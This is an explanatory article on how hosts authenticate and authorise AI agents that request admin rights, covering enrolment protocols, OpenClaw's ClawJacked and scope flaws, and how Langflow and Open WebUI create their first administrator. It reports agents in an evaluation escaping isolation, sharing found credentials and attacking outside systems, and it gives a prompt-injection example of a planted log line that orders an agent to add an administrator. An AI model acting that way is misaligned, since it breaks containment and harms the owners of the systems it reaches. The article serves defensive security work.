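# Authenticating AI systems that ask for administrative access to a new host

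## What a host needs to know about an AI system before trusting it

Authentication is how a computer establishes who or what is connecting to it. People usually authenticate with a password, a phone or a fingerprint, and ordinary programs with a secret that an administrator installed in advance. AI agents now ask the same computers for the same permissions. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a command line or an API (an interface through which one program calls another). Neither method suits an agent well, because it has no fingerprint and, on a first connection, no administrator has installed a secret for it. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a paper on legal infrastructure for AI agents, systems that receive agents' requests need to establish who is acting and what they may do, but the protocols that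 govern permissions were mostly developed for web applications and human users.

The host is the computer, server or service that receives the connection. Administrative access, the riskiest thing an agent can ask a host for, lets the agent change the host's configuration, its accounts or other parties' permissions. It is also called superuser, root or admin access.

Suppose a shipping company, Halden Freight, keeps its delivery records on a server. Ruth Amsel, who manages Halden's systems, has asked a contractor, Calder Support, for help. Calder runs a maintenance agent that installs security updates and removes old accounts on its customers' machines. The agent connects to the Halden server for the first time, gives its name as Calder's maintenance agent and asks for administrative access. Calder is the operator, the organisation that runs the agent and is responsible for it, and Amsel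 is the user, the person the agent works for. The server has no record of the agent, and anyone who has heard of Calder could connect with the same name and request.

The agent's request may well be reasonable. Amsel wants it to remove a former employee's account, which takes administrative rights on most systems. Halden therefore can't refuse every newcomer that asks for them.

### Authentication, authorisation and levels of access

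The server has to establish who is connecting, which is authentication, and what that party may do, which is authorisation. People often confuse the two, partly because a login screen seems to do both. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, separates them because they fail differently. An authentication failure lets an impostor in under Calder's name, while an authorisation failure lets the real Calder agent do something that nobody at Halden agreed to. An agent can hold a valid credential and still lack the authority for a particular request, so the review recommends that hosts decide on each action as it comes rather than rely on broad trust at the start.

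Hosts often express authorisation as scopes, which are named permissions attached to an identity. With read access, the maintenance agent can open the server's update log and see which patches are missing. With write access, it can replace an outdated settings file for the delivery database. With administrative access, it can create an account for somebody else and give it administrative rights too.

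Administrative access differs in kind from read and write access because it lets the holder change the access rules themselves. An intruder with read access can copy the delivery records and one with write access can corrupt them, but Amsel can shut either one out afterwards. An intruder with administrative access can shut out Amsel, add a second account to come back through, or switch off the log that would have shown the first. However, write access to a script that an administrator's account runs every night amounts to administrative access once the script runs.

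### Keys, signatures, certificates and tokens

Passwords work poorly for first contact between an agent and a host because the two sides need to share the secret beforehand, and whoever checks a password could also use it. Public-key cryptography avoids both problems. The agent's software generates a private key, which it keeps, and a matching public key, which it can give to anyone. Applying the private key to a message produces a signature. Anyone with the public key can check the signature against the message, and the check succeeds only if the matching private key signed exactly that message. Deriving the private key from the public key is infeasible in practice.

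The Halden server can send the agent a random number it has never used before and get it back signed, which shows that the other party can currently use the private key. Without a fresh number, an eavesdropper could replay an old signature. The private key is the agent's identity key, and the matching public key serves as the agent's identifier.

This check shows only that the other party controls a key. An attacker can generate a key pair in a moment and produce signatures that verify just as well as Calder's. A certificate links a key to a name. It is a short document containing a public key, a name and an expiry date, signed by a certificate authority, a third party whose own public key the host already trusts. If the authority has certified a key as Calder Support's, the server can accept it as Calder's without having seen it before. Halden then depends on how carefully the authority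 checked that the key was Calder's.

A token is a piece of data that records a permission somebody has already granted. If Amsel approves read access for one day, the server or a separate login service issues a token stating the scope and expiry time, and the agent attaches it to each later request. Anyone who holds a bearer token can use it, while a key-bound token also requires a signature from a particular private key.

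### What the key belongs to

Even if the signature verifies and the certificate carries Calder's name, it is still unclear what the server has identified. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) separate four kinds of non-human identity: the model, the configured agent, the running process, and the authority that a person or organisation has delegated to it. They warn that conflating these leads to solutions that don't match the problem. When a host deals with an unfamiliar system, it also helps to treat the operator as a separate identity.

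| What "identity" can refer to | In the example | Evidence a host could check | What the evidence leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model weights, the trained numbers behind the model's behaviour | The language model that Calder uses | A hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the weights | Who is running the model, and with what instructions |
| Agent software: code, standing instructions, tools | Calder's maintenance program | The developer's signature on the code | Who started this copy, and for whom |
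| Running instance | The one copy connecting this evening | A short-lived certificate for that process | What the process will do next |
| Operator | Calder Support | A certificate in Calder's name | Which of Calder's agents is calling, or whether a thief has the key |
| User | Ruth Amsel | A signed statement or token from her | Whether the program presenting it is the one she meant |

The condition in each row can hold even when the others fail. Otsuka and colleagues note that two deployments of the same weights share one model identity, even if they behave quite differently. Developers often publish a model card that describes a model's training and intended use, but the card does not cryptographically guarantee that the running model matches it. One agent configuration may run as thousands of instances at once, and a certificate for each process only tells these instances apart. Every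 current mechanism authenticates what Otsuka and colleagues call the container but does not examine the content, meaning the weights, the standing instructions and the intent behind the next action.

*aiAuthZ* (July 2026) describes a gateway between agents and the tools they call that authenticates software and users separately. The program that runs the agent logs in with a service token, which identifies the program and never a user. Likewise, proof that Calder's software is calling gives the Halden server no evidence that Amsel asked for anything. Each user has a separate secret key and attaches a code computed with it to every message. The gateway treats whoever most recently sent a message with a correct code in that session as the active user, and ignores the program's own report of who is active. The program must repeat that message's identifier on every tool call. The identifier ties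 a call to the user's latest message but doesn't show that the message asked for that call.

Longer chains make this worse. The maintenance agent might pass the account clean-up to a second agent, which calls a tool, which contacts the server. Surapani and colleagues describe five layers in such a chain: the human user, the operator, the main agent, its sub-agents and the tools. The server has direct contact only with the last caller. Its information about the other layers comes through intermediaries, any of which may introduce errors.

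### Why AI agents are harder to identify than ordinary programs

A nightly backup script also has code, a running copy and an owner, so much of the problem existed before AI agents. Agents add to it in several ways.

Anyone with the files can copy a model, a software package or a key, and the copies are cryptographically identical. If Calder starts fifty instances with one identity key, the server identifies them all as one agent. Unlike copies of a backup script, these instances may act differently, because the same model can produce different actions from the same input. For the same reason, a host cannot recognise an agent by its behaviour.

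Agents may also exist for only seconds. In *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026), the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, notes that conventional access management assumes long-lived human accounts, whereas agents are short-lived, update themselves and may act for many users at once. The group recommends giving each agent a short-lived identity tied to verifiable facts, such as a signature over its current code and model, which the host validates again at every critical operation. The Kantara Initiative, a digital-identity body, set out to extend its existing risk framework to AI agents and concluded that they needed a separate one, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*. The risks Kantara lists include credentials that outlive their agent and "identity drift", in which an agent's capabilities grow while its level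 of trust stays the same.

Unlike a backup script, which does what its code specifies, an agent acts on what it reads, including text written by strangers. Suppose that, while checking the Halden update log, the maintenance agent finds a planted line instructing it to add a new administrator. If the model follows it, the agent's key, certificate and token all remain valid. Surapani and colleagues class this attack, known as prompt injection, as a way around authorisation and a version of the "confused deputy" problem, in which an intermediary uses its own legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none.

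Finally, agents often borrow a person's login or share one with other programs. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* reports on a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, another industry body, in which 43 percent of organisations used shared or generic accounts for AI agents, 36 percent gave agents their own dedicated identities, 31 percent let agents operate under a human user's identity, and 12 percent were unsure. The shares overlap because many organisations do more than one of these. Otsuka and colleagues cite a lower figure, 21.9 percent, for organisations that treat agents as independent identities, so the exact proportion is uncertain, but both figures are a minority. Consistent with this, 68 percent of organisations in the Alliance's survey could not clearly tell human activity from agent activity, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations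 Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026).

### NIST's case for giving agents identities of their own

In February 2026, the cybersecurity centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NCCoE, issued a concept paper for public comment. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) consists mostly of questions. What information must an agent's identity contain, and should that identity expire with the task? Should it depend on particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries? What counts as strong authentication for an agent, and how should its keys be issued and revoked? How can anyone set the minimum necessary permissions for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict? Booth and colleagues propose to answer these questions with existing standards, including OAuth,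 which governs how access tokens are issued, and SPIFFE, which gives running programs cryptographic identities.

The project's first phase covers agents inside enterprises, where the organisation can see and control them, and excludes external agents from untrusted sources. Calder's agent is close to the boundary between these groups. Halden has a contract with Calder, but until the server has confirmed that the connection comes from Calder, it is dealing with an external agent of unknown origin.

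By August NIST had moved from asking questions to making an argument. In NIST's *Back to the Future*, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo object above all to people giving agents their own credentials. Access management exists so that an organisation can hold someone accountable for an action, which a shared login prevents. If Amsel had given the maintenance agent her password, Halden's log would attribute all the agent's deletions to her. The agent would also have all her permissions, whether or not the job needed them, and Halden could not revoke its access without revoking hers. Running an agent on someone's machine under their account has much the same effect. Static API keys and bearer tokens are no better as identification, because anyone who obtains one can use it.

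Fisher and Galluzzo want organisations to treat agents as "first-class entities with their own unique identifiers, credentials, and associated entitlements", and to tie these to the identity of the user or system that operates the agent. The tie to an operator matters as much as the identifier, since a unique key with no owner on record would leave Halden with nobody to contact. They also think constant human approval can't replace proper identities, because people who see too many requests begin to approve them by reflex. They concede that the consumer case is harder, because a business has little control over the agent a customer brings and may not be able to tell it from the customer.

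Giving an agent a separate identity makes its actions easier to attribute and its access easier to revoke, but does much less to improve its conduct. Even with its own key, the maintenance agent that obeys the planted line in the log still creates the unwanted administrator, but the log now shows which agent did it, and Halden can withdraw that agent's access without affecting Amsel's. NIST acknowledges something similar, warning that even a tightly limited agent may widen its own access by exploiting vulnerabilities or coming across abandoned credentials.

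Fisher and Galluzzo hold that agent identity should build on established standards, while Otsuka and colleagues conclude that nobody can derive identity infrastructure for agents by extending what was designed for people. The two positions are closer than they sound, because SPIFFE was made for software, and Otsuka and colleagues rate that approach the most mature option for authentication. Their objection is stronger on delegation, where no production-ready standard lets every host along a chain of agents trace a request back to the person who started it. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, NIST published ten design tenets in October 2026, after more than 600 responses to the concept paper, and acknowledges that present standards and technology do not fully meet all of them. A practice guide with worked implementations is due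 to follow.

### The threat

Halden has to prevent any unrecognised program, person or AI system from getting administrative access. A party is unrecognised if no one entitled to decide has ever linked it to those rights. This includes a stranger's program that uses Calder's name, and a thief who has copied Calder's genuine key and whose signatures therefore all verify. It also includes whoever planted the line in the update log, who never connects to the server as an administrator but directs an agent that does.

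In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported tests of two OpenAI models on its hardest simulated company network. The models started without domain credentials and gained administrative control of the target systems in every completed run. Their safeguards were off, they faced no human defenders, and a router fault that AISI had not intended helped them (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026; Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026).

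An intruder may not need much skill if it can find a working credential. John Fiske, who chairs Kantara's risk group, cites an attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during cybersecurity evaluations. Biometric Update reports that the independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had set up an unauthorised channel between themselves, and that around 700 of them took part in the attack. They discovered working Hugging Face credentials, shared access information and exploited vulnerabilities to reach systems and data outside their test environment. Fiske raised the case while warning about agents that pose as human users, but the details fit stolen credentials better. A host that checks only whether a credential is valid cannot detect that hundreds of unapproved parties are using it.

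In guidance published in May, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) and international partners advise organisations to introduce agents incrementally, keep them to low-risk tasks, and strictly control their privileges. A request for administrative access on a first connection goes far beyond what this advice supports. The Halden server could follow the advice by recording the agent's key, letting the agent read the update log, and holding the rest of the request until Amsel or a colleague has reviewed it.

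## The first connection and the enrolment of a new key

Before the Halden server can hold a request for review, it has to record which key made the request. Enrolment is when a host records an identity key for the first time and decides what the key's holder may do. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers, calls this step pairing. Its developers have published the protocol and advisories on how it failed, so an outsider can follow a first connection in detail.

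OpenClaw connects to its user's messaging apps, calendars and development tools and acts on the user's behalf. According to *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026), a report by Oasis Security, which sells access management for AI agents, OpenClaw gained over 100,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub in five days. Its central component is the gateway, a server program that stores the configuration, manages chat sessions and passes instructions to the agent. Anyone who controls the gateway controls the agent, so the gateway is the host that must authenticate new clients. These clients include a command-line program, a browser dashboard called the Control UI, phone apps and other automated programs. Suppose Halden runs a gateway on its server and Calder's maintenance agent connects to it.

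### The handshake

OpenClaw's *Gateway protocol handshake* and OpenClaw's *Gateway protocol auth* set out the exchange:

1. The gateway sends a challenge containing a nonce (a value it uses for this connection only) and the current time.
2. The client replies with the role and scopes it wants, the gateway's shared password or token, and a device record. The record holds the client's public key, an identifier computed from that key's fingerprint, the nonce, the time and a signature.
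3. The gateway checks the reply. If the key is new, it stores a pairing request and waits for an approver, unless a rule for automatic approval applies. An unanswered pairing request expires after five minutes.
4. Once the key has approval, the gateway issues a device token for that device in that role, and reports which scopes the connection actually has.

"Operator" has two meanings here. Calder is its agent's operator because it answers for the agent. In OpenClaw, an operator is any client that controls the gateway, and Calder's agent would connect in this role. The other common role, node, is for devices that offer functions to the gateway, such as a phone's camera or a computer's command line. The gateway issues a separate token for each device and role, so a laptop that serves in both roles has two tokens, and Amsel can withdraw one and leave the other working.

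OpenClaw's scopes resemble the read, write and admin levels that Halden would use anyway. According to its *Operator scopes* page, `operator.read` covers status, lists and logs, and `operator.write` covers sending messages and invoking tools. `operator.admin` allows configuration changes and satisfies every other operator scope. A separate scope, `operator.pairing`, covers managing enrolled devices.

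Clients that connect with the shared password or token all present the same secret, so the gateway cannot use it to identify a particular client, as it can with a device key. A correct secret shows only that someone gave it to the client or that the client guessed it.

### The acceptance rule

For a client that presents a device key, the checks amount to one rule:

accept ⇔ Verify(pk, m, σ) = 1 and n = n₀ and pk ∈ A and S ⊆ G(pk, r)

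Here pk is the client's public key, m is the message it signed, and σ is the signature. The nonce in the message is n, and n₀ is the nonce the gateway has just sent. A is the set of approved keys. S is the set of scopes the client requests, and G(pk, r) is the set of scopes an approver has granted to that key in role r. In G, `operator.write` counts as including `operator.read`, and `operator.admin` counts as including everything.

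The signature check blocks a party that knows an enrolled device's identifier and public key, neither of which is secret, but lacks the private key. The signed message includes the role and the scopes, so an intermediary that changes "read" to "admin" invalidates the signature. The gateway also recomputes the identifier from the public key, which stops a client from presenting its own key under another device's identifier.

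The nonce check blocks the replay of an old signature but not a live relay, in which a false gateway gets a fresh nonce from the real one, has the client sign it, and forwards the signature. Clients guard against this by verifying the gateway's identity. OpenClaw lets them pin the gateway's certificate, which means they store its fingerprint and reject any certificate that doesn't match.

The third condition blocks clients that have not been enrolled, and the fourth blocks an enrolled client that asks for more access than its approver granted. If Amsel has granted Calder's agent `operator.read` and the agent reconnects asking for `operator.admin`, it meets the first three conditions but should still not get administrative access.

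The first two conditions do not keep out an impostor with a newly made key, which passes them as easily as Calder's does. Suppose Amsel was expecting Calder tonight and thinks it 90 percent likely that the connection is Calder's. After the signature verifies, she should still think it 90 percent likely, because an impostor's signature would have verified too. She has learned only that the other party holds the private key matching the public key it just sent. The signature helps her identify Calder only when she can compare the key with one she already had for Calder, and then an impostor has practically no chance of passing.

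### Trust on first use and its alternatives

A host with nothing to compare the key with can accept it on the first connection, record it and require the same key from then on. This is called trust on first use. SSH, the standard tool for logging in to remote machines, uses it in the other direction, with the user's program checking the server's key. The program prompts the user to trust the key on the first connection and warns if the key later changes.

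Trust on first use gives continuity, meaning that every later connection that passes the rule comes from a holder of the key used in the first. If an impostor made the first connection instead of Calder's agent, the host gives the impostor's key the same protection. OpenClaw gives Amsel less warning of an impostor than SSH would, because it derives a device's identifier from its key. If the real agent later connected with a different key, the gateway would treat it as another new device and report no mismatch. Amsel might notice two devices with the same display name, if she looked.

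Authentication therefore depends on how the host approves the first key. Automatic approval takes the least effort. The host accepts any key that arrives in circumstances it considers safe, usually based on the network address. An address is weak evidence about a program, since everything running on the same machine or behind the same router may share it. OpenClaw's *Node pairing* describes an automatic method that uses better evidence. When a node asks to enrol from a private network address, the gateway logs in to the requesting machine over SSH, runs a command that prints the device's identity, and approves the request only if the identifier and public key match it exactly. Another machine on the same network would fail this test. But the gateway must already trust the requesting machine's SSH key and be able to log in to it, which Halden could hardly expect with a contractor's computers.

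A person can also confirm a code. In an experimental OpenClaw feature for enrolling nodes by invitation, the owner compares a six-digit code and then approves a description of the node. Amsel could telephone Calder and ask a technician to read out the code on their side. If an impostor's request arrived at the same moment, its code would have a one-in-a-million chance of matching Calder's, provided the impostor couldn't choose its code. The designer has to prevent that choice. If the code were just six digits of the key's fingerprint, an attacker who knew Calder's code could generate key pairs until one matched, which would take about a million tries on average and which a computer could do quickly. The approver also has to compare the codes, because the node itself supplies the name, platform and functions in the description, so reading them doesn't confirm who sent them.

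Prior registration removes the gap. Calder gives Halden the fingerprint of its agent's public key before the first connection, through a channel both already trust, and the gateway then accepts only that key. A weaker but more convenient method is to register a one-time secret instead. OpenClaw can generate a setup link that contains the gateway's address, a single-use token that expires after ten minutes and, if the gateway can provide one, a certificate pin. Using the link enrols a key, so an eavesdropper who opens it before Calder does enrols their own key in place of Calder's. Revoking the link later does not remove the device that used it.

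| Method | What the host relies on | How an impostor could still enrol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic approval by address | The connection's apparent origin | By sending from, or through, a trusted address |
| Code confirmed by a person | The approver's comparison over a second channel | If the approver skips the comparison |
| One-time setup link | Secrecy of the link for ten minutes | By using the link first |
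| Key registered in advance | The route by which the fingerprint arrived | By substituting a fingerprint before registration |

Registering keys in advance is the most secure option but the most awkward for agents, because an operator that starts a new instance with a new key for every job would have to register each one. OpenClaw already has a version of this problem. Clients in temporary containers generate a new key pair on every run, and where local approval is automatic, each run enrols as a new device. The gateway deletes old records of this kind because the list would otherwise gain a stale entry with every run. A key that lasts for one run can't link a client to its earlier runs, so trust on first use then means trusting a new key on every run.

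### ClawJacked

In February 2026 Oasis Security demonstrated a flaw, codenamed ClawJacked (The Hacker News, 2026), in a gateway that approved connections based on their address. By default, the gateway listens only on localhost, also called loopback, the address a computer uses to connect to itself. Its designers trusted connections from localhost because they expected the clients to be the user's own tools.

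A web page open in the user's browser also runs on the user's computer. Browsers restrict how a page may read data from other sites, but they let it open a WebSocket, the two-way connection the gateway uses, to localhost. The server must therefore check the Origin header, in which the browser names the site the page came from. In Oasis's attack, the victim visits a malicious page, and its script connects to the gateway and tries passwords. The gateway exempted local connections from its limit on failed attempts and didn't log the failures. Once the script had the password, it registered as a device, and the gateway approved it without a prompt because the request was local.

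Oasis tested the full attack on a test gateway, starting from an unrelated website and ending in a conversation with the user's agent, and nothing on the screen showed that it had happened. With that access, a script could read the configuration and logs and list every connected device. Oasis says an attacker could also have the agent search private messages for credentials or run commands on paired machines, and compares this to a takeover of the whole workstation.

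The attack met all four conditions of the acceptance rule. The script had its own key, signed properly and received scopes through a recorded approval. But the gateway had added the key to the approved set based on an address, so the password was the only real obstacle.

OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, reproduces the developers' advisory as *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026). The advisory confirms the mechanism but calls the issue "serious, but conditional". The attack required a gateway that used a guessable password and a user who opened the page. Oasis's opening claim that any website could take over a developer's agent is too broad because it includes gateways protected by a long random token. Oasis's account of the attack does specify a password.

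### The guessing arithmetic

If a secret has N equally likely values and an attacker can try r of them per second, trying them all takes N/r seconds, and the attacker succeeds in half that time on average. Oasis measured "hundreds" of guesses per second from a browser, so 500 is a reasonable round figure for r.

| Secret | Possible values | Time to try all at 500 a second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One of the 100 most common passwords | 100 | 0.2 seconds |
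| A word from a 100,000-word dictionary | 100,000 | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| An entry in a list of 10 million leaked passwords | 10 million | 5.6 hours |
| Eight random lower-case letters | 2.1 × 10¹¹ | 13 years |
| A random 128-bit token | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 2.2 × 10²⁸ years |

The first two rows agree with Oasis, which says that trying a list of common passwords takes under a second and a large dictionary a few minutes. The script runs only while the page stays open, so even the guessing in the third row would often take longer than the visit. A faster connection makes no practical difference for the token, because an attacker making a trillion guesses a second would still need about 5 × 10¹⁸ years on average.

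A limit on attempts helps most with passwords in the middle of the table. If the gateway allowed ten guesses a minute, trying the whole dictionary would take about a week, but the hundred most common passwords could still be guessed within ten minutes. The limit also has to cover every method of authentication. GCVE's *CVE-2026-41333* (2026), an entry in another vulnerability database, describes a later way to get around OpenClaw's limit and keep guessing at a weak shared password by mixing two forms of authentication. Version 2026.3.31 fixed this.

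### Which number and which version

Accounts of ClawJacked disagree on its CVE number, the standard public identifier for a security flaw, which matters to anyone checking an installation. Particle.news' *OpenClaw Patches ‘ClawJacked’ Takeover Flaw as Ecosystem Faces Ongoing Security Threats* labels it CVE-2026-25253. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), published by Spain's cybersecurity institute, shows that this number belongs to an earlier flaw, fixed in version 2026.1.29, in which OpenClaw took a gateway address from a web link and sent its token there without asking the user. The correct number is in NVD's *CVE-2026-32025*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database that describes the password guessing and links to the developers' advisory.

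Paganini (2026), in *ClawJacked flaw exposed OpenClaw users to data theft*, gives the patched version as 2026.2.26. The advisory, NVD, Oasis and SecurityWeek's *OpenClaw Vulnerability Allowed Websites to Hijack AI Agents* all give 2026.2.25, so that is the version to rely on. This mistake did little harm, because 2026.2.26 also contains the fix, but the wrong CVE number could lead an administrator to think that a gateway patched in January was safe.

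Since the patch, the gateway checks the Origin header of all direct browser connections, limits failed guesses from browsers even when they connect locally, and no longer silently approves browser clients other than its own web interfaces.

### Scopes that clients gave themselves

In ClawJacked, the gateway approved a key it should have held back. In another group of OpenClaw flaws, the gateway treated the scopes a client requested as the scopes the client had. It compared S with itself instead of with G(pk, r), so the comparison always succeeded.

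OSV's *GHSA-553v-f69r-656j* (2026) covers versions 2026.2.22 to 2026.2.24. A client that already had the shared password or token could attach an unapproved device identity, signed with its own new key, and request `operator.admin`. The gateway granted the scope without waiting for approval. If Halden had given Calder the gateway password so that the maintenance agent could read logs, the agent, or anyone who had obtained the password from Calder, could have become an administrator with a newly generated key. The signature would have been valid, so checking it adds little without the third condition. The developers now require approval for such sessions, and shipped the change in the same release as the ClawJacked fix.

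OSV's *GHSA-48vw-m3qc-wr99* (2026) describes a flaw involving clients with no key. Some organisations put a separate server, called a trusted proxy, in front of the gateway to log people in and forward their requests with their identity attached. The gateway allowed Control UI sessions that came through the proxy to connect without a device identity. Without a key, a client has no pairing record, so the gateway had no approved scopes to check. The safe default is to give such a client no scopes, but before version 2026.3.22 the gateway let the session keep any privileged scopes it had declared. The proxy may have identified the person correctly, but nobody had approved administrative access for that person's session.

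The same mistake appeared on other routes. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-22172* (2026), connections that used the shared password or token could declare their own scopes until version 2026.3.12. OSV's *CVE-2026-53821* (2026) again concerns proxied dashboard clients. Until version 2026.5.18, the gateway accepted the scopes they declared before comparing them with what the server had approved, so an unpaired client could get `operator.admin`. Four fixes for one kind of error suggest that the code enforced the rule separately on each route into the gateway, and that developers corrected each route only after it failed. A host that computes the granted scopes in one place, starting from an empty set, would be easier to check.

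The severity of these flaws depends on how much access the shared secret is meant to give. The unapproved-identity flaw scored 5.3 out of 10 and CVE-2026-22172 scored 9.4, although both let a holder of the secret become an administrator. The scorers assumed that an attacker needs the same prior access in both cases, but they rated the resulting harm differently. OpenClaw's developers treat anyone with the secret as a trusted operator of that gateway, so in their view the holder gains little from an extra scope. The higher score is more accurate for an organisation that gives the secret to contractors who need only read access.

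### The rules in late 2026

According to its documentation, OpenClaw now requires every connection to sign the gateway's nonce. If a client without a device identity connects under a permitted exception, the gateway clears the scopes the client declared, unless that exception explicitly preserves them. One exception that preserves them is for an internal helper that connects to the gateway on the same machine. The documentation describes each device's approved record as the lasting source of its roles and scopes. Only an approver who already holds `operator.admin` can approve a request for that scope, and the tokens a phone receives through the standard setup code don't include it. A changed public key also needs explicit approval.

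By default, the gateway still silently approves a first enrolment from the same machine, as well as later requests from local devices for a new role or wider scopes. *Operator scopes* states, to the contrary, that an enrolled device never gets broader access silently, so an administrator who read only that page would miss the exception described in *Node pairing*. Browsers no longer qualify for silent approval, and neither does a connection whose headers show that a proxy forwarded it, even if it arrives from the loopback address.

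OpenClaw's justification is that a program running under the user's own account could already read the shared token from disk, so a prompt would add little. This is a fair argument for a personal laptop. It also means that any other AI agent with command-line access under the same account is inside the trust boundary, whether or not the user trusts it.

The developers point out some cases where the argument fails. The gateway treats a connection through an SSH tunnel as local, because the tunnel ends on the gateway's own machine. Suppose Halden gives Calder the gateway password and an SSH key that permits only forwarding. Calder's agent cannot read any files on the server, yet the gateway treats it like Amsel's own tools and can enrol its key without telling her. For such keys, and for Macs with several users, the documentation describes a setting, `autoApproveLocal: false`, that sends local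 requests for new devices, roles and scopes to a person for approval. Metadata updates, such as a new operating-system version, are still approved automatically.

Even with that setting on, OpenClaw's developers describe scopes as a guardrail among parties who already trust one another. They advise against using scopes to separate parties who don't, and recommend separate gateways instead, under separate operating-system accounts or on separate machines. Following this advice, Halden would give Calder's agent its own gateway, so a mistake in enrolment would expose the systems that gateway can reach but not Amsel's.

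## Creating administrators and approving requests for admin rights

A separate gateway for Calder's agent would start with no enrolled devices and no accounts, so at first nobody could approve anything on it. Every new self-hosted service has this problem. Administrators normally get their rights from another administrator, but the first one has to get them some other way.

| How the first administrator appears | Who could take the role instead |
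| --- | --- |
| A default account with a published password | Anyone who can reach the login page, until somebody changes the password |
| The first person to register | Whoever reaches the sign-up form first |
| A command run on the machine | Anyone who can run commands there, perhaps through the service itself |
| A password or one-time secret set before first use | Anyone who can read the file, log or message that contains it |

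### The first person to register

Open WebUI, a self-hosted web interface for language models, uses registration by default. According to Open WebUI's *Roles*, the first account on a fresh installation becomes an administrator. If Amsel installs it on a server reachable from the internet, someone else who finds the address could register before her and become an administrator.

Suppose, for illustration, that strangers' programs try to register at random moments, once an hour on average. If Amsel registers ten minutes after starting the service, the chance that a stranger's program registered first is 1 − e^(−1/6), or about 15 percent. If she waits eight hours, the chance is above 99.9 percent. Keeping the service off the network until she has registered removes the risk from outside. If a stranger's program does register first, she will find out, because her own account won't have administrative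 access.

Open WebUI also lets the installer put an administrator's email address and password in environment variables, settings that the program reads when it starts. If the database is empty, the program creates that account and turns off sign-up. This removes the delay between starting the service and registering the administrator, but anyone who can read the settings can get the password, so the documentation recommends a secrets manager. An administrator can then reopen sign-up and assign new accounts a "pending" role, which gives no access until an administrator approves them.

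OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2730* (2026) describes a race condition in how Open WebUI handled logins through a company directory (LDAP) or an outside login provider (OAuth). The program checked whether any users existed, then chose a role, then saved the new account. If several people logged in for the first time at the same moment, each check could find an empty database, and each person could become an administrator. An attacker needed an account with the directory or login provider and had to log in at the same time as the real administrator.

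Version 0.9.0, released in April 2026, reverses the order. It saves every new account with the ordinary default role, counts the accounts, and promotes the new user only if the count is one. If two users log in simultaneously and both accounts are saved before either count, both counts come to two and nobody is promoted, although the developers say that one of the two will become the administrator. Having no administrator is inconvenient for Amsel, but much safer than having two. The change does not prevent a stranger who logs in alone before her from becoming the administrator.

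Other platforms create administrators in various ways. Claworc's *First-time setup* describes a form that appears when the database is empty, and a command that does the same job from the machine. OpenWork's *Create the first administrator* recommends starting a private installation with public sign-up off and using a dedicated setup page. LlamaIndex's self-hosted LlamaCloud can give admin rights to the first user, a list of email addresses, or everyone whose address matches a pattern. The company describes the pattern as a temporary override. It depends on the login provider having verified each address and on the pattern not being too broad.

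### Langflow's default superuser

Langflow, a tool for building AI agents and workflows, used to make every visitor an administrator. An older edition of its *API keys and authentication* describes the visual editor automatically signing in all users as superusers by default. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-9103* (2026) reproduces IBM's description of the consequence in versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0. The automatic login endpoint gave long-lived superuser tokens to anyone who could reach it over the network, without asking for a password.

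Langflow administrators who followed the advice to disable automatic login and require passwords could still have a superuser account with a published password. According to *Hardcoded Langflow Default Superuser Vulnerability*, an advisory on versions up to 1.10.1, Langflow created a superuser whose name and password were both `langflow`. It was meant to remove this account when an administrator disabled automatic login, but the removal failed if the account had a record of a previous login, which automatic login created in normal use.

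The current edition of Langflow's *API keys and authentication* describes much stricter defaults. Official packages and container images ship with automatic login off. Langflow won't start until the installer has set a superuser password, and it rejects `langflow` as that password. The sign-up endpoint remains open by default, but new accounts stay inactive until a superuser activates them. Langflow allows only five login attempts a minute from each network address, but the installer still needs to choose a good password.

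Upgrading doesn't turn off automatic login if an existing settings file explicitly enables it, because that setting overrides the new default. Even after automatic login is disabled, earlier sessions and API keys remain valid, and each API key has all the privileges of the user who created it. An intruder who made a superuser key before the upgrade can keep using it, so the administrator needs to review the keys and delete any that nobody recognises.

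### Running code as a route to administrator

Requiring a command on the host to create an administrator keeps out people who can't run commands there, but a flaw in the web application can give ordinary users that access. Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2025-57760 langflow* reproduces a flaw that researchers at Check Point found in Langflow versions up to 1.5.0. In the test, Langflow ran with authentication on in a container (an isolated environment that holds a program and its files). A newly registered ordinary user sent code to an endpoint meant for validating it, and the endpoint ran the code. This gave the user a command line inside the container, where they created an administrator by running `langflow superuser`. The command did not check whether a superuser already existed.

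The new administrator could read every user's data and stored credentials, reset other users' passwords and delete their accounts. When NVD (2025) published its record on 25 August, no patched version was public. The flaw mattered most on installations with automatic login off, because with it on, every visitor to the editor was already a superuser.

Langflow is designed partly to run code that its users write. Because ordinary users could run code in the same container as the administrative command, only the web interface separated them from superusers. The old convention of treating anyone with command-line access to a machine as its administrator was reasonable when only administrators had that access.

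Langflow responded by requiring authentication for the command and adding a setting that disables it. The command is still enabled by default, although the current documentation recommends turning it off. These measures close only one route to superuser access. By default, Langflow signs login sessions with a secret key stored on the server. Code running under the same account as Langflow may be able to read that key and sign a session in a superuser's name, or change the account database directly. Langflow's documentation describes its settings for blocking users' code as authorisation controls, not an isolation boundary. Langflow also offers a sandbox that runs code in a small virtual machine, but it covers only two of the components that can run code.

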